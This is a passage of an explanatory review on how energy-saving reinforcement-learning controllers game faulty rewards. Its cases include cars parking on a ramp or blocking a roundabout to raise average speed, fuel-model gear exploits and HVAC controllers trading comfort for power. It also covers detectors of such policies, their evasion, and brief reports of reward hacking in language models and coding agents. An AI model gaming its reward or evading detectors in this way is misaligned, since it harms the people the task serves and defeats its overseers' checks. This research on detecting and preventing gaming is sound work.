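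| Time gap | 2 seconds | 0.01 |
| Time gap | 6 seconds | 0.03 |

The penalty for leaving the permitted range is by far the largest of these. It equals the penalty for burning 10 gallons an hour in every vehicle of the platoon, so the car has little to gain by leaving the range to save fuel. The time-gap penalty mildly encourages smaller gaps within the range.

Every term in this reward is a penalty, as in version 1, and the survival bonus of 1 is gone. The bonus is unnecessary here because an override prevents collisions. If the car cannot end the episode early by crashing, every policy collects the same number of bonuses, so adding them does not change which policy scores best.

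A crawling car could avoid the time-gap penalty by stopping completely. For a fixed gap of 100 metres, the penalty is 0.05 per step at 10 metres per second, 0.25 at 2 metres per second and almost 0.5 just above 1 metre per second. At 1 metre per second or less it switches off, presumably because the time gap becomes infinite when the car stands still. The other terms and the overrides therefore have to discourage full stops.

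### What happens to a car that tries to stop

The controller has two overrides. The first forces the car to brake at 3 metres per second squared when the gap falls to a minimum:

h_min = 6 × (v × 34/30 + 1 − v_lead)

where v_lead is the speed of the vehicle ahead. This is the distance at which the car would hit that vehicle in six seconds if it were travelling slightly faster than it really is. The exaggeration matters when both vehicles drive at the same speed. At 30 metres per second, a rule based on their true speeds would calculate that they never collide and would tolerate a gap of one metre. With the exaggerated speed, the minimum gap is 30 metres.

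The second override forces the car to accelerate at 1.5 metres per second squared when the gap reaches a maximum:

h_max = the larger of 120 metres and 6v

The limit is 120 metres at speeds up to 20 metres per second and 180 metres at 30 metres per second. If both rules could apply, braking takes priority. The 0.6 penalty applies outside these same two limits, which discourages the network from relying on the overrides.

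Suppose the automated car stands still 30 metres behind a leader that is moving at a steady 10 metres per second. The gap grows by 10 metres every second and reaches 120 metres after nine seconds. Until then, neither gap penalty applies and the car pays only for fuel. After that, the second override takes over:

| Time | Car's speed | Gap | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m/s | 30 m | The car is at rest and pays no gap penalty |
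| 9 s | 0 m/s | 120 m | The override forces it to accelerate |
| 15.7 s | 10 m/s | 153 m | The car matches the leader's speed and the gap peaks |
| 22.3 s | 20 m/s | 120 m | The network regains control |

The car spends more than 13 seconds outside the permitted range and loses about 8 points for it. Even if resting had saved an average of 2 gallons an hour across all 25 vehicles, nine seconds of rest would have earned only about 1 point. If the network then braked as hard as it could, the car would stop after another 6.7 seconds with the gap back at exactly 120 metres, and the override would immediately make it accelerate again. A controller that repeatedly stopped the car would create its own stop-and-go driving, which burns fuel and incurs the acceleration penalty.

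The maximum gap thus limits how much less than the leader a car can travel, as a fixed trip length would have done more precisely. In a 50-second episode, a leader at 10 metres per second covers 500 metres. A car that starts 30 metres behind it can fall back by another 90 metres before the override acts, and so travel 90 metres less than the leader. Under a reward that penalises fuel use per second, travelling a shorter distance in itself reduces the penalty, which may partly explain why version 3 stayed at the largest gap allowed.

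### Whose fuel the reward counts

Counting the whole platoon's fuel changes which manoeuvres improve the reward. For example, a manoeuvre might save the automated car 10 millilitres of fuel but make each of the 24 drivers behind it burn one millilitre more. Versions 1 and 2 counted only the automated car's fuel, so the manoeuvre would improve the reward. Under version 3 it would make the reward worse, because the platoon burns 14 millilitres more in total. The automated car's fuel now makes up only one twenty-fifth of the average, and most of the reward depends on how smoothly the followers can drive.

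These effects take time to appear because a change in the first car's speed has to pass through one driver after another. Jang and colleagues note that an automated car's action may need hundreds of time steps to affect the reward meaningfully. If an episode is too short, it can end after the followers have slowed down but before they burn the fuel needed to accelerate again. Version 3 therefore used longer episodes, in addition to counting the followers' fuel.

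However, counting the whole platoon's fuel use does not remove the incentive to stop. If the automated car blocks the lane, the 24 vehicles behind it also stop, and 25 stationary cars burn very little fuel. The design therefore still needs the overrides or some other penalty on large gaps.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement in version 3 came from counting the platoon's fuel. The team changed the episode length and gave the network the leader's recent speeds at the same time, and the published history includes no separate tests of these changes.

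The reward for the controller used in the four-car test in 2021 counted only the automated car's own fuel, as in version 2. Lichtlé and colleagues had tried including the platoon's fuel, but saw more improvement without it. In simulated congestion, their controller still reduced fuel use by 16 percent for the automated car and by 10 percent on average for the vehicles in the platoon. A car that brakes less sharply usually lets the drivers behind it drive more smoothly, so saving its own fuel can save theirs too.

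The two results are not directly comparable because the earlier platoon had only 5 followers and the episodes and observations differed. Together they suggest that a reward based on the car's own fuel use can work but does not protect the followers when saving the car's fuel makes them use more. A designer who rewards only the car's fuel savings should therefore measure the platoon's fuel use separately.

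### Four cars on the road in 2021

The four-car test was the first time the team ran a learned controller from this simulator on Interstate 24. On 6 August 2021, four automated Toyota RAV4s completed three runs in a line with seven human-driven cars. They ran safely, and their speeds and gaps were close to what the simulator predicted. Traffic was light that day, so there was little to smooth. The team estimated fuel savings by replaying the recorded drives in simulation, rather than from fuel measurements on the road. In these replays, the automated car used fuel 8 percent more efficiently than a simulated human driver, with small gains for the followers.

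During preparation for the road, the controller began to slow the car at high speed when the gap ahead exceeded 150 metres, which made the gap even larger. This looks like gaming, but Lichtlé and colleagues attribute it to forgetting. The penalty on gaps above 120 metres worked so well that such gaps rarely occurred later in training, and the network gradually lost what it had learned about handling them.

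On a real highway, such gaps can appear suddenly when the vehicle ahead changes lane, or when the radar stops detecting it on a bend and reports the default distance of 250 metres. The team therefore blended the network's output with a fixed acceleration of 0.75 metres per second squared. The two have equal weight at a gap of 120 metres, and by 150 metres the fixed value makes up about 95 percent of the command. The team also used FollowerStopper as a safety layer and told drivers to switch the system off if they had any doubts.

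The reward penalised what the slowing car was doing, so this was a failure to generalise, not specification gaming. It resulted from how the team had suppressed the large gaps in training. When a penalty or an override keeps a learner out of certain situations, its learned behaviour in those situations needs to be tested separately.

### The version that ran on 100 cars

The controller in the November 2022 test adjusted two settings of the car's own adaptive cruise control, the system that holds a set speed and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The settings were the maximum speed and the following distance, which had three options of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. The team switched from acceleration commands to cruise-control settings because only a few of its vehicles could accept the former, while nearly 100 could accept the latter.

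After the change, the network no longer received the distance to the vehicle ahead, only a signal that showed whether there was one within about 80 metres. The car's cruise control still measured the distance and used it to brake. Jang and colleagues also added a penalty for the squared difference between the car's speed and the Speed Planner's target. If the target is 10 metres per second, the penalty at each step is 100 times the coefficient for a stationary car, but only equal to the coefficient for a car at 9 metres per second. This directly discourages stopping, which the acceleration controller's reward did not do.

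Even so, the team's simulations showed another way to save fuel without smoothing traffic. The team trained one network for low speeds and one for high speeds, and compared each with simulated human driving. The table shows results for the low-speed network alone in free-flowing traffic and, in all three scenarios, for the combination that the team deployed. The savings are calculated from the published miles-per-gallon figures, and the ranges cover two designs of the Speed Planner.

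| Simulated traffic | Controller | Fuel saved per mile | Average speed, human baseline → controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flowing | Low-speed network alone | 25–29% | 72 → 47–52 mph |
| Free-flowing | Deployed combination | None | 72 → 72 mph |
| Stop-and-go wave | Deployed combination | 17–23% | 40 → 39 mph |
| Bottleneck | Deployed combination | 3% | 12 → 13 mph |

The low-speed network made its largest fuel savings on an open road, where there were hardly any waves to smooth, by slowing traffic by 20 miles an hour or more. Judged on fuel economy alone, it would have looked like the best network for free-flowing traffic, so the speed column matters as much as the fuel column. The team used it only below 60 miles an hour and used the high-speed network above that. In free-flowing traffic, the combination saved no fuel but did not slow traffic.

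The deployed controller improved miles per gallon by 9 percent in a separate simulation of a congested drive recorded on Interstate 24, with 4 percent of vehicles automated. The results vary so much because the savings depend on how much stop-and-go driving there is to remove. The 23 percent in the development history is near the top of the range and is not typical of an average day.

On the road, the team limited the speed setting further after drivers gave feedback on comfort. The setting could not be more than 15 miles an hour below the car's average speed over the last second, or more than 5 above it. A final rule kept it between 20 and 73 miles an hour. When that average was below 15 miles an hour, these rules always produced a setting of 20, whatever the network's output, so the network could not stop the car by choosing a low speed. The manufacturer's cruise control would still stop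 the car behind a stationary vehicle.

Every car also had a human driver. The consortium trained 170 drivers to keep about 100 cars on the road at a time. They drove in assigned lanes on fixed routes, and the learned controller was meant to operate only westbound, where morning congestion builds up. Lee and colleagues describe a mixed fleet of Nissans, Toyotas and Cadillacs. The learned controller that Jang and colleagues describe ran on the Nissans, and a different controller ran on a group of Toyotas.

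The test lasted from Monday 14 to Friday 18 November, and the main fleet ran the learned controller on three of the five days:

| Day | Main fleet | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | More than 80 Nissans with ordinary cruise control | Delays, missing target speeds and direction errors in five trial cars |
| Tuesday | None, because of bad weather; eight trial cars | None listed |
| Wednesday | More than 80 Nissans with the learned controller | Direction errors; Speed Planner offline for about ten minutes |
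| Thursday | More than 80 Nissans with the learned controller | Speed Planner slow or unresponsive |
| Friday | 100 Nissans with the learned controller | None listed |

These were software and communication faults. On Monday, for example, the speed setting in the trial cars jumped to 59 miles an hour while the cars were stopped, which is the opposite of what a fuel-saving loophole would produce. The crashes and stopping that Jang and colleagues attribute to early rewards occurred in simulation, with controllers that never ran on the 100 cars.

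### What the field data can show about fuel

The test took place on a stretch of highway where 276 cameras, spread over 4.2 miles, recorded about 600,000 vehicle trajectories each morning. The researchers estimated each vehicle's fuel use from these trajectories, using a model based on the vehicle's type, speed and acceleration and the slope of the road. On average, the cameras followed a vehicle for only 18 seconds and 311 metres at a time, so the data consist mostly of short fragments of trips.

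The main difficulty is that nobody knows how much fuel the same traffic would have used on the same morning without the automated cars. Jang and colleagues considered comparisons between days unreliable because traffic varies so much. Instead, they grouped vehicles by their distance behind the nearest active automated car, using data from Wednesday to Friday between 7 and 9 in the morning. If the automated cars smooth traffic, the vehicles close behind them should drive more steadily than those further back.

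Speeds varied less and estimated fuel use was lower close behind an automated car. In slower traffic on Friday, the team's measure of the spread of speeds and accelerations was 10.2 for vehicles within 300 metres of an automated car and 14.4 for those 300 to 600 metres behind.

The fuel result is harder to interpret than the steadier speeds. Vehicles close behind an automated car also drove more slowly on average, and Jang and colleagues measured fuel use per unit of time. On that measure, even a traffic jam would look efficient. Showing that the automated cars saved fuel would require comparing fuel use per mile, or comparing vehicles travelling at similar average speeds.

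The groups may also have differed in other ways. The automated cars kept to certain lanes and routes, so the vehicles far behind them may have been in different places or traffic conditions. Jang and colleagues also compared the days and found a narrower spread of speeds on Friday than on Monday or Tuesday. But Tuesday had bad weather, and they had already warned against reading much into differences between days. They call their findings preliminary and say further analysis could change them.

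The scale of the test also limits what it could show. Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency* suggested that one such car could influence up to 20 vehicles around it. Automated cars accounted for about 1 percent of the week's data points, while the simulations mostly assumed 4 percent or more. However, the 1 percent figure includes both directions of traffic and hours when few automated cars were driving.

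Later publications have not settled the question. The abstract of the consortium's overview of the field test, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (*IEEE Control Systems*, 2025), describes the control system but gives no figure for fuel saved. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses more than 500,000 trajectories from the same stretch of Interstate 24 to study how much smoothing stop-and-go waves could reduce emissions. Its data come from nine weeks of ordinary morning traffic in 2024, so it does not measure the effect of the 100 cars in 2022.

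## Wrong weights, wrong measures and wrong boundaries

The early rewards for the Interstate 24 cars measured fuel per second, although the team wanted to improve miles per gallon, and the first two versions also left out the fuel used by the cars behind. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sorted such errors into three kinds, according to how the proxy differs from the intended objective. They tested nine faulty proxies in simulation to see which ones a learner would exploit.

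*Misweighting* means that the proxy contains the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a city wants short commutes and, to reduce carbon emissions, gentle acceleration. If the reward gives acceleration too little weight, the controller will shorten commutes even when this raises emissions.

In an *ontological* misspecification, the reward and the true objective use different quantities for the same concept. For example, several walking-robot rewards use the mechanical power of the joints as a proxy for energy use, but a standing robot's motors draw current even when its joints are still.

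A *scope* error occurs when the proxy covers too small an area, period or group. Pan and colleagues imagine a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. An energy example is a reward that counts only the automated car's own fuel, as the first two Interstate 24 versions did.

These categories are useful because each calls for a different repair. A designer can correct a wrong weight by changing a coefficient. Wrong measures and wrong boundaries require a new measurement, because no coefficient can make joint power include the current that a standing robot draws, or make the automated car's fuel use include the fuel burned by the cars behind it.

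### The car that stays on the ramp

The best-known experiment in the study replaces commute time with average speed. Pan and colleagues simulated a highway where automated cars had to merge from an on-ramp into a stream of simulated human drivers. These drivers followed the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula that the Interstate 24 team also used. The network set each automated car's acceleration based on the positions and speeds of that car and the cars directly ahead and behind.

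The true reward favoured short commutes and low accelerations. The proxy replaced commute time with the mean speed of the vehicles. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses the same task as a benchmark, and its version has weights of 1 for commute time or speed, 1 for acceleration and 0.1 for the spacing between cars. The two rewards therefore differ only in the first term.

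Pan and colleagues trained policies of many sizes on the proxy and scored them on the true reward. They varied the number of adjustable weights by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. With the smaller networks, the automated cars merged and slowed the highway traffic slightly, but with the larger ones they stopped on the ramp. The highway cars, which greatly outnumbered them, no longer had to slow for merging traffic, so the mean speed rose. Mean commute time also rose, because the people in the stopped cars were stuck.

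An invented example shows how one stopped car can have this effect. Suppose 20 cars on the highway and one automated car on the ramp each have two kilometres left to drive. All 21 cars average 20 metres per second if the automated car merges, but the other 20 average 25 metres per second if it stops.

| | Car merges | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 highway cars | 20 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of the automated car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
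| **Mean speed of all 21** | **20 m/s** | **23.8 m/s** |
| Trip time of each highway car | 100 s | 80 s |
| Trip time of the automated car | 100 s | never arrives |
| Mean trip time, if counting ends after 10 minutes | 100 s | 105 s |

Stopping raises the mean speed by 19 percent. In general, if N highway cars speed up from v to v′ when one car stays behind, the mean rises whenever

v′ > v × (1 + 1/N)

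The more highway cars there are, the less the stopped car's speed of zero lowers the average. Twenty highway cars have to speed up by more than 5 percent to outweigh it, while four would have to speed up by more than 25 percent.

Commute time is a better measure, but switching to it can still leave a scope error, because the result depends on where the designer draws the boundary. In the example, the highway cars save a total of 400 seconds, so the stopped car's delay outweighs their savings only if counting continues for more than 500 seconds. If counting ended after five minutes, the mean trip time would be 90 seconds and stopping would again look better than merging.

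Average speed was a reasonable choice of proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used this task in *Correlated Proxies* to test a remedy that keeps the learner close to a base policy. They found that higher speeds went with shorter commutes when the automated cars drove roughly as people do. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between the proxy and the true objective under their own learned policies. A designer who checked the proxy against ordinary traffic would have approved it, because ordinary drivers do not stop on the ramp to keep other traffic moving faster.

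### Nine proxies, five failures

The other tasks were setting the level of social distancing in a simulated epidemic, giving insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. The table lists all nine proxies. A "yes" in the last column means the true reward dropped sharply at some network size, where the kind of behaviour also changed.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell | Abruptly |
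|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Mean speed in place of commute time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed monitored only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Health cost penalised too little | Weights | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost ignored | Measure | Yes | Yes |
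| Riverraid | Movement penalised too little | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Measure | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Measure | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to misalignment, and in four of those cases the change was abrupt. Only one of the four weighting errors caused misalignment, compared with three of the four wrong measures and the single scope error. The proxy closest to an energy objective gave acceleration too little weight and did no measurable harm. The results show that a faulty proxy can be optimised heavily without causing misalignment, but the proportions are weak evidence of how often real rewards fail, because there were few cases and the researchers constructed them all.

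Whether the diabetes case counts as a failure also depends on whose objective is taken as the true one. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk further but used more insulin, which raised the overall cost of treatment. Pan and colleagues scored this as a failure from the viewpoint of a patient who cannot afford the treatment.

Pan and colleagues call the abrupt cases *phase transitions*, by analogy with water freezing. A designer who tested several small networks on the on-ramp task would have seen cars merge every time, and could not have predicted from the trend that a larger network would stop them on the ramp. The change is abrupt because merging and refusing to merge are different strategies with little between them, and a driver who hesitates halfway down the ramp gets the benefits of neither.

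### Recognising a bad policy without the true reward

In traffic control, the true reward may be available only occasionally or not at all. Pan and colleagues therefore asked whether a program could recognise a harmful policy from its actions alone. Their benchmark, Polynomaly, contains 74 trained policies from the traffic and epidemic tasks. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic according to its true reward, and the team left out ambiguous ones. For each task, the detector also receives a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. For the on-ramp task, this policy was a network with one hidden layer of four units.

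The baseline detectors run the unknown policy and, every few steps, compare its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same situation. They calculate the distance between the two sets of probabilities using either the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, then take the mean or the range of these distances over the run. A large result marks the policy as suspicious.

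Each figure below is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

| Proxy | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-ramp, wrong weights | 81% | 81% | 76% |
| On-ramp, speed monitored only near the merge | 75% | 75% | 57% |
| On-ramp, speed in place of commute time | 53% | 55% | 71% |
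| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 89% | 89% | 74% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 45% | 60% | 88% |

Each detector does well on some proxies and little better than guessing on at least one other. Both averaging detectors nearly fail on the parked cars, the most drastic behaviour in the set. The range detector does better there but is weak when the reward measures speed only near the merge. So an engineer who does not yet know what is wrong with the reward cannot tell which detector to trust.

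Even with better formulas, the method also could not distinguish gaming from real improvement, because both make a new policy differ from the trusted one. Pan and colleagues add that the learner will optimise against any detector built into training, so the detector would have to be robust to evasion.

### Cars that had not yet entered the simulator

Four years before that study, another traffic controller blocked a road because of an unintentional scope error. In *Simulation to Scaled City*, Jang, Remer and colleagues (2018) trained two automated cars to lead small groups of cars that drove in a human style into a roundabout from the north and the west. The main part of the reward was highest when every car travelled near the maximum speed. They report that without further penalties, the policy "learns to game the simulator" by blocking one entrance so that cars on the other route could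 travel very fast.

The trick worked because a car in the simulator had no speed until it emerged from the entrance. The reward calculation therefore left out cars waiting behind the blockage, even though on a real road those drivers would be sitting in a queue.

The team responded by subtracting 1.5 points per step for each car at a complete stop and another point for each car at or below 0.3 metres per second. A stationary car therefore lowered the reward by 2.5 points, while the speed term could add at most 1, so blocking the entrance with a stopped car no longer produced a net gain.

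This repair penalises the car that causes the blockage, which the simulator can detect, but does not count the queue behind it. A car creeping at just over 0.3 metres per second would avoid both penalties while still holding up traffic, although its low speed would reduce the main term. The network already received the number of cars waiting at each entrance as an input, so the reward could also have included a penalty for those cars.

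The blocking occurred in simulation. The corrected policy later drove model cars in a 1:25-scale city at the University of Delaware, where it slowed the western group to let the northern one pass. Compared with a run in which every car used the human-driver formula, average travel time fell from 15.7 to 14.8 seconds and the longest trip from 24.0 to 18.7 seconds. Average speed also fell, from 0.26 to 0.23 metres per second, so a designer judging by mean speed would have rejected the better controller. The evidence is thin because there were only three trials and a single baseline run. The policy also performed this well only when the team had added random noise during training, and the version trained without noise sometimes caused collisions.

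### Fuel models with jumps

Even an energy proxy that measures the right quantity for the right vehicles can reward strange driving because of the shape of its fuel curve. In an accurate model of a particular car, fuel use jumps when the car changes gear. In their article on the Interstate 24 controllers, Jang and colleagues warn that an optimiser may exploit these jumps, so driving at a constant speed would no longer use the least fuel.

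The Interstate 24 team trained on smoothed models instead, which Khoudari, Almatrudi and colleagues (2023) describe in *Reducing Detailed Vehicle Energy Dynamics to Physics-Like Models*. They started from Autonomie, vehicle simulation software developed at Argonne National Laboratory, and ran each type of vehicle through its gears, speeds and pedal positions. From these data they built a model that calculates fuel use from speed, acceleration and slope, but still has the jumps. Finally, they fitted a smooth formula to it. For a midsize sedan at constant speed on a flat road, the fuel rate in grams per second is

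C(v) = 0.198 + 0.0211v + 0.0000278v³

where v is the speed in metres per second. They allowed no negative coefficients, so the curve can only bend upwards.

The next table compares this sedan with a hypothetical car that shifts up just above 20 metres per second. At 20 metres per second, the hypothetical car is still in the lower gear with its engine turning fast, and by 22 it is in the higher gear.

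| Way of driving | Smoothed sedan | Invented car with a gear jump |
|---|---|---|
| Steady 18 m/s | 0.741 g/s | 0.74 g/s |
| Steady 20 m/s | 0.843 g/s | 0.93 g/s |
| Steady 22 m/s | 0.959 g/s | 0.87 g/s |
| Half the time at 18, half at 22 | 0.850 g/s | 0.805 g/s |

Driving at a steady 20 metres per second covers the same distance in the same time as the alternating pattern. The smoothed sedan uses slightly less fuel at the steady speed, but the invented car uses 13 percent less by alternating, because it avoids the high fuel use just below the gear change. Speeding up and slowing down also uses fuel, but not enough to cancel this saving if the driver is gentle. In the formula for the sedan, changing speed at 0.1 metres per second squared adds about 0.01 grams per second on average over a full cycle.

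An upward-bending fuel curve removes the incentive to mix speeds because the average of two points on it always lies above the curve. For a fixed distance and time, any mixture of speeds uses at least as much fuel as driving steadily at the average speed. Khoudari and colleagues also require fuel use to rise ever more steeply as acceleration increases, so that uneven acceleration uses more fuel than even acceleration. They call these properties "convexity", although the full formula is not convex in the mathematical sense.

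Smoothing makes the model less accurate for any single car but arguably more accurate for traffic as a whole. Khoudari and colleagues plotted curves for 11 makes and models of midsize SUV, which changed gear at different speeds. Averaging the curves turned the large jumps into many small ones, and the smooth formula approximated that average well. A controller that alternated speeds to suit one gearbox would save nothing for most of the drivers behind it and would make them follow a new wave of speed changes.

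For a designer who controls only one car, the gear jumps are real and a saving that uses them is legitimate. *Learning-Based MPC for Fuel Efficient Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a controller for a single car that sets the gear as well as the engine torque and brake force, and balances fuel use against how closely the car follows a planned route and speed. Exploiting a gear change is therefore specification gaming only when the reward is supposed to represent a mixed stream of traffic.

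Smoothing does not affect the incentive to stop, since the smoothed sedan still burns least per second at rest.

### Do more capable learners game more?

Pan and colleagues concluded in 2022 that more capable learners often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. Besides network size, they varied three other things that can make a learner more capable. In the traffic task, rounding the controller's accelerations to finer steps left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. In the epidemic task, more accurate information about infections slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that penalised movement too little first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although Pan and colleagues do not count that proxy among their five failures.

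The other Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the ordinary game score, which comes partly from destroying enemies. Larger networks shot less, but they also steered better and survived much longer. This skill raised the true score as well as the proxy, because the game also awards points for passing checkpoints. However, some of the trained policies found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game carried on. The plane then survived without shooting or moving, just as a car can save fuel by standing still.

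*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes the largest gap between proxy and true reward in a set of policies from the gap that a particular search finds. Making a learner more capable can change either one. A larger network can represent more policies, which may include worse exploits, while longer training or a better algorithm searches the same set more thoroughly. Neither change does harm if the policies with the highest proxy reward also have high true reward.

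More recent work on simulated robots shows that even a small network can exploit a faulty reward. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a humanoid on one laptop, using a network with three hidden layers of 128 units. When told to stand still, the robot crept forward. Its reward for matching the commanded speed was nearly flat around the target and still gave 85 percent of the maximum at 0.2 metres per second, so even a small advantage from moving was enough to outweigh the loss. A penalty proportional to speed reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

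After Bora removed the penalty on the waist joint, the same robot also twisted its waist to the 45-degree limit and kept it there. The usual statistics did not reveal the problem, because this policy earned more reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (in 2.8 percent of cases against 5.3 percent).

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) planted flaws in three simulated control tasks. In one, a four-legged robot earned a bonus for combining hard ground contact with forward speed, a flaw meant to imitate a sensor failing under load. A policy acting at random would rarely trigger such bonuses, but a standard learning algorithm found them in all three tasks and did worse on the real task as a result. As with the NetHack agent, the flaws did harm only once a learner searched well enough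 to find them. When the researchers screened out experiences that would have pulled the policy towards the bonus, the same algorithm did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

Task performance does not always fall when a learner exploits a proxy. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using a reward model that judged success from camera images. In simulation, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of failures from opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. On a real arm, success rose from 10.8 to 17.5 percent of trials, and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 to 24.2 percent. A test that only checked whether the true success rate had fallen would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures. Some of the proxies that passed in 2022 could have had similar side effects.

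None of these three studies was designed to compare small learners with large ones, so they neither confirm nor overturn the 2022 result on network size. Evidence from language models is mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports more reward hacking in a larger model, while *SpecBench* (2026) finds less in stronger coding agents, but still some in all of them.

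The effect of greater capability on an energy-saving controller depends on which behaviours earn more reward. The robot that Fu and colleagues studied switched from standing to walking with more training, because walking scored higher. Cars on the ramp controlled by larger networks parked instead of merging, for the same reason.

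## Penalties for what the energy objective left out

When a controller saves energy by neglecting its task, designers usually add a penalty term to the reward to cover whatever they left out. The controller can still neglect the task if the energy it saves raises the reward by more than the penalty lowers it. The penalty's weight therefore determines how much energy the controller will use to avoid a given amount of harm. Building climate control is a good example because it mainly involves trading off two quantities, energy and discomfort.

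### One hot afternoon at two exchange rates

Suppose an office would reach 34 °C on a hot afternoon with the cooling off, and its occupants are comfortable up to 26 °C. Each degree of cooling takes 0.5 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity per hour. The reward for the five hottest hours is

reward = −(energy in kWh) − k × (degree-hours above 26 °C)

One degree-hour is one degree above the limit for one hour, and k is the comfort weight. The table uses these invented figures and ignores the time the room takes to warm up.

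| Policy | Energy | Degree-hours | Reward at k = 1 | Reward at k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 26 °C | 20 kWh | 0 | **−20** | −20 |
| Hold 30 °C | 10 kWh | 20 | −30 | −15 |
| Cooling off | 0 kWh | 40 | −40 | **−10** |

Full cooling scores best at a weight of 1, and switching the cooling off scores best at 0.25. The best choice changes at 0.5, the amount of electricity needed to prevent one degree-hour. Partial cooling never scores higher than both extremes, because both terms of the objective are linear. Lowering the weight from 0.6 to 0.55 therefore changes nothing, but lowering it further to 0.45 turns the cooling off.

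Squaring the temperature excess makes the change gradual. With an hourly penalty of k × (degrees above 26)², the best policy lets the room settle 0.25/k degrees over the limit. A weight of k = 0.125 gives 28 °C, and the cooling stays off only at weights of about 0.03 or less. However, no weight holds the room at exactly 26 °C, because the first fraction of a degree adds almost nothing to the penalty.

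### Energy and comfort in simulated buildings

*An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues, 2024) compared learned controllers for heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) with hand-written rules in a simulated office and a simulated data centre. Every 15 minutes the controllers chose set-points, the temperatures at which heating and cooling switch on. The reward penalised power use and degrees outside a comfort range, with equal weights. Cooling set-points could go no higher than 30 °C, so no controller could let a building heat up without limit.

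In the data centre, an algorithm called TD3 earned more reward than the rules in all three climates. It did so by using less power and leaving the permitted range of 18 to 27 °C far more often:

| Climate | Average power, rules → TD3 | Saving | Time outside the range, rules → TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 6.62 → 6.25 kW | 5.5% | 0.003% → 29.9% |
| Mixed | 17.55 → 16.85 kW | 4.0% | 0.003% → 17.3% |
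| Hot | 25.64 → 24.02 kW | 6.3% | 0.003% → 14.9% |

The published averages show the relative weights of power and temperature behind this result. In the hot climate, TD3 gained about 0.081 points per step by using less power and lost about 0.015 in temperature penalties. The penalty for all its time outside the range was only as large as the penalty for using another 300 watts, and TD3 saved 1,600 watts.

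The breaches were small, never more than 0.7 °C above the limit in the hot climate, and Manjavacas and colleagues point out that the figures for time above the limit would, on their own, make TD3 look worse than it was. The reward penalised how far the temperature strayed, so a small excess drew only a small penalty even if it lasted many hours. Whether such an excess is acceptable depends on whether 27 °C is a preference or a limit that protects the equipment.

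In the office, the hand-written rules earned more reward than any learned controller. A controller that chose its set-points at random would have ranked first on energy use alone. It used 17 to 25 percent less power than the rules, but the office was outside the comfort range about 60 percent of the time.

Manjavacas and colleagues also retrained the best algorithm for each building with comfort weights of 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. Discomfort fell most between 25 and 50 percent. Power use generally rose as comfort improved, but it hardly rose in the office in the cool climate. In two cases a weight of 100 percent gave slightly worse comfort than 75 percent. Further tests at 95, 97 and 99 percent suggested that the equipment had reached its physical limit and that a larger weight could not help.

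Controllers in most buildings do not make this exchange step by step. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello et al., 2026) reports that PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers remain the most widely used type in industry. A PID controller corrects the difference between actual and desired temperature based on the difference's current size, its accumulated total over time and its rate of change. People choose the desired temperature, conventionally 20 °C in winter and 24 °C in summer, and the controller uses the energy needed to maintain it.

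According to the review, reinforcement learning in such a system can tune the PID controller, replace it, work with a controller that plans ahead using a model of the building, or choose set-points for the existing controllers. The simulated controllers above chose set-points. With too low a comfort weight, this arrangement produces a bad set-point, which the PID controller then holds accurately. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues also describe a design that first calculates a range of efficient compromises between comfort and energy and then selects one, which postpones the decision about how to weigh comfort against energy until the alternatives are known.

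### Why a weight fails in another building

The critical weight in the office example was 0.5 because preventing one degree-hour took 0.5 kWh. An old cooling unit that needs 1.2 kWh to prevent one degree-hour would raise the critical weight to 1.2. A weight of 1, which was high enough in the office example, would then make switching off the best policy. A larger building also raises the critical weight, because energy use grows with floor area but the thermostat reading doesn't.

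Climate also changes the balance. Under the same rules, the simulated data centre used nearly four times as much power in Arizona as in Washington State, so the energy term was nearly four times as large even though the weights were equal.

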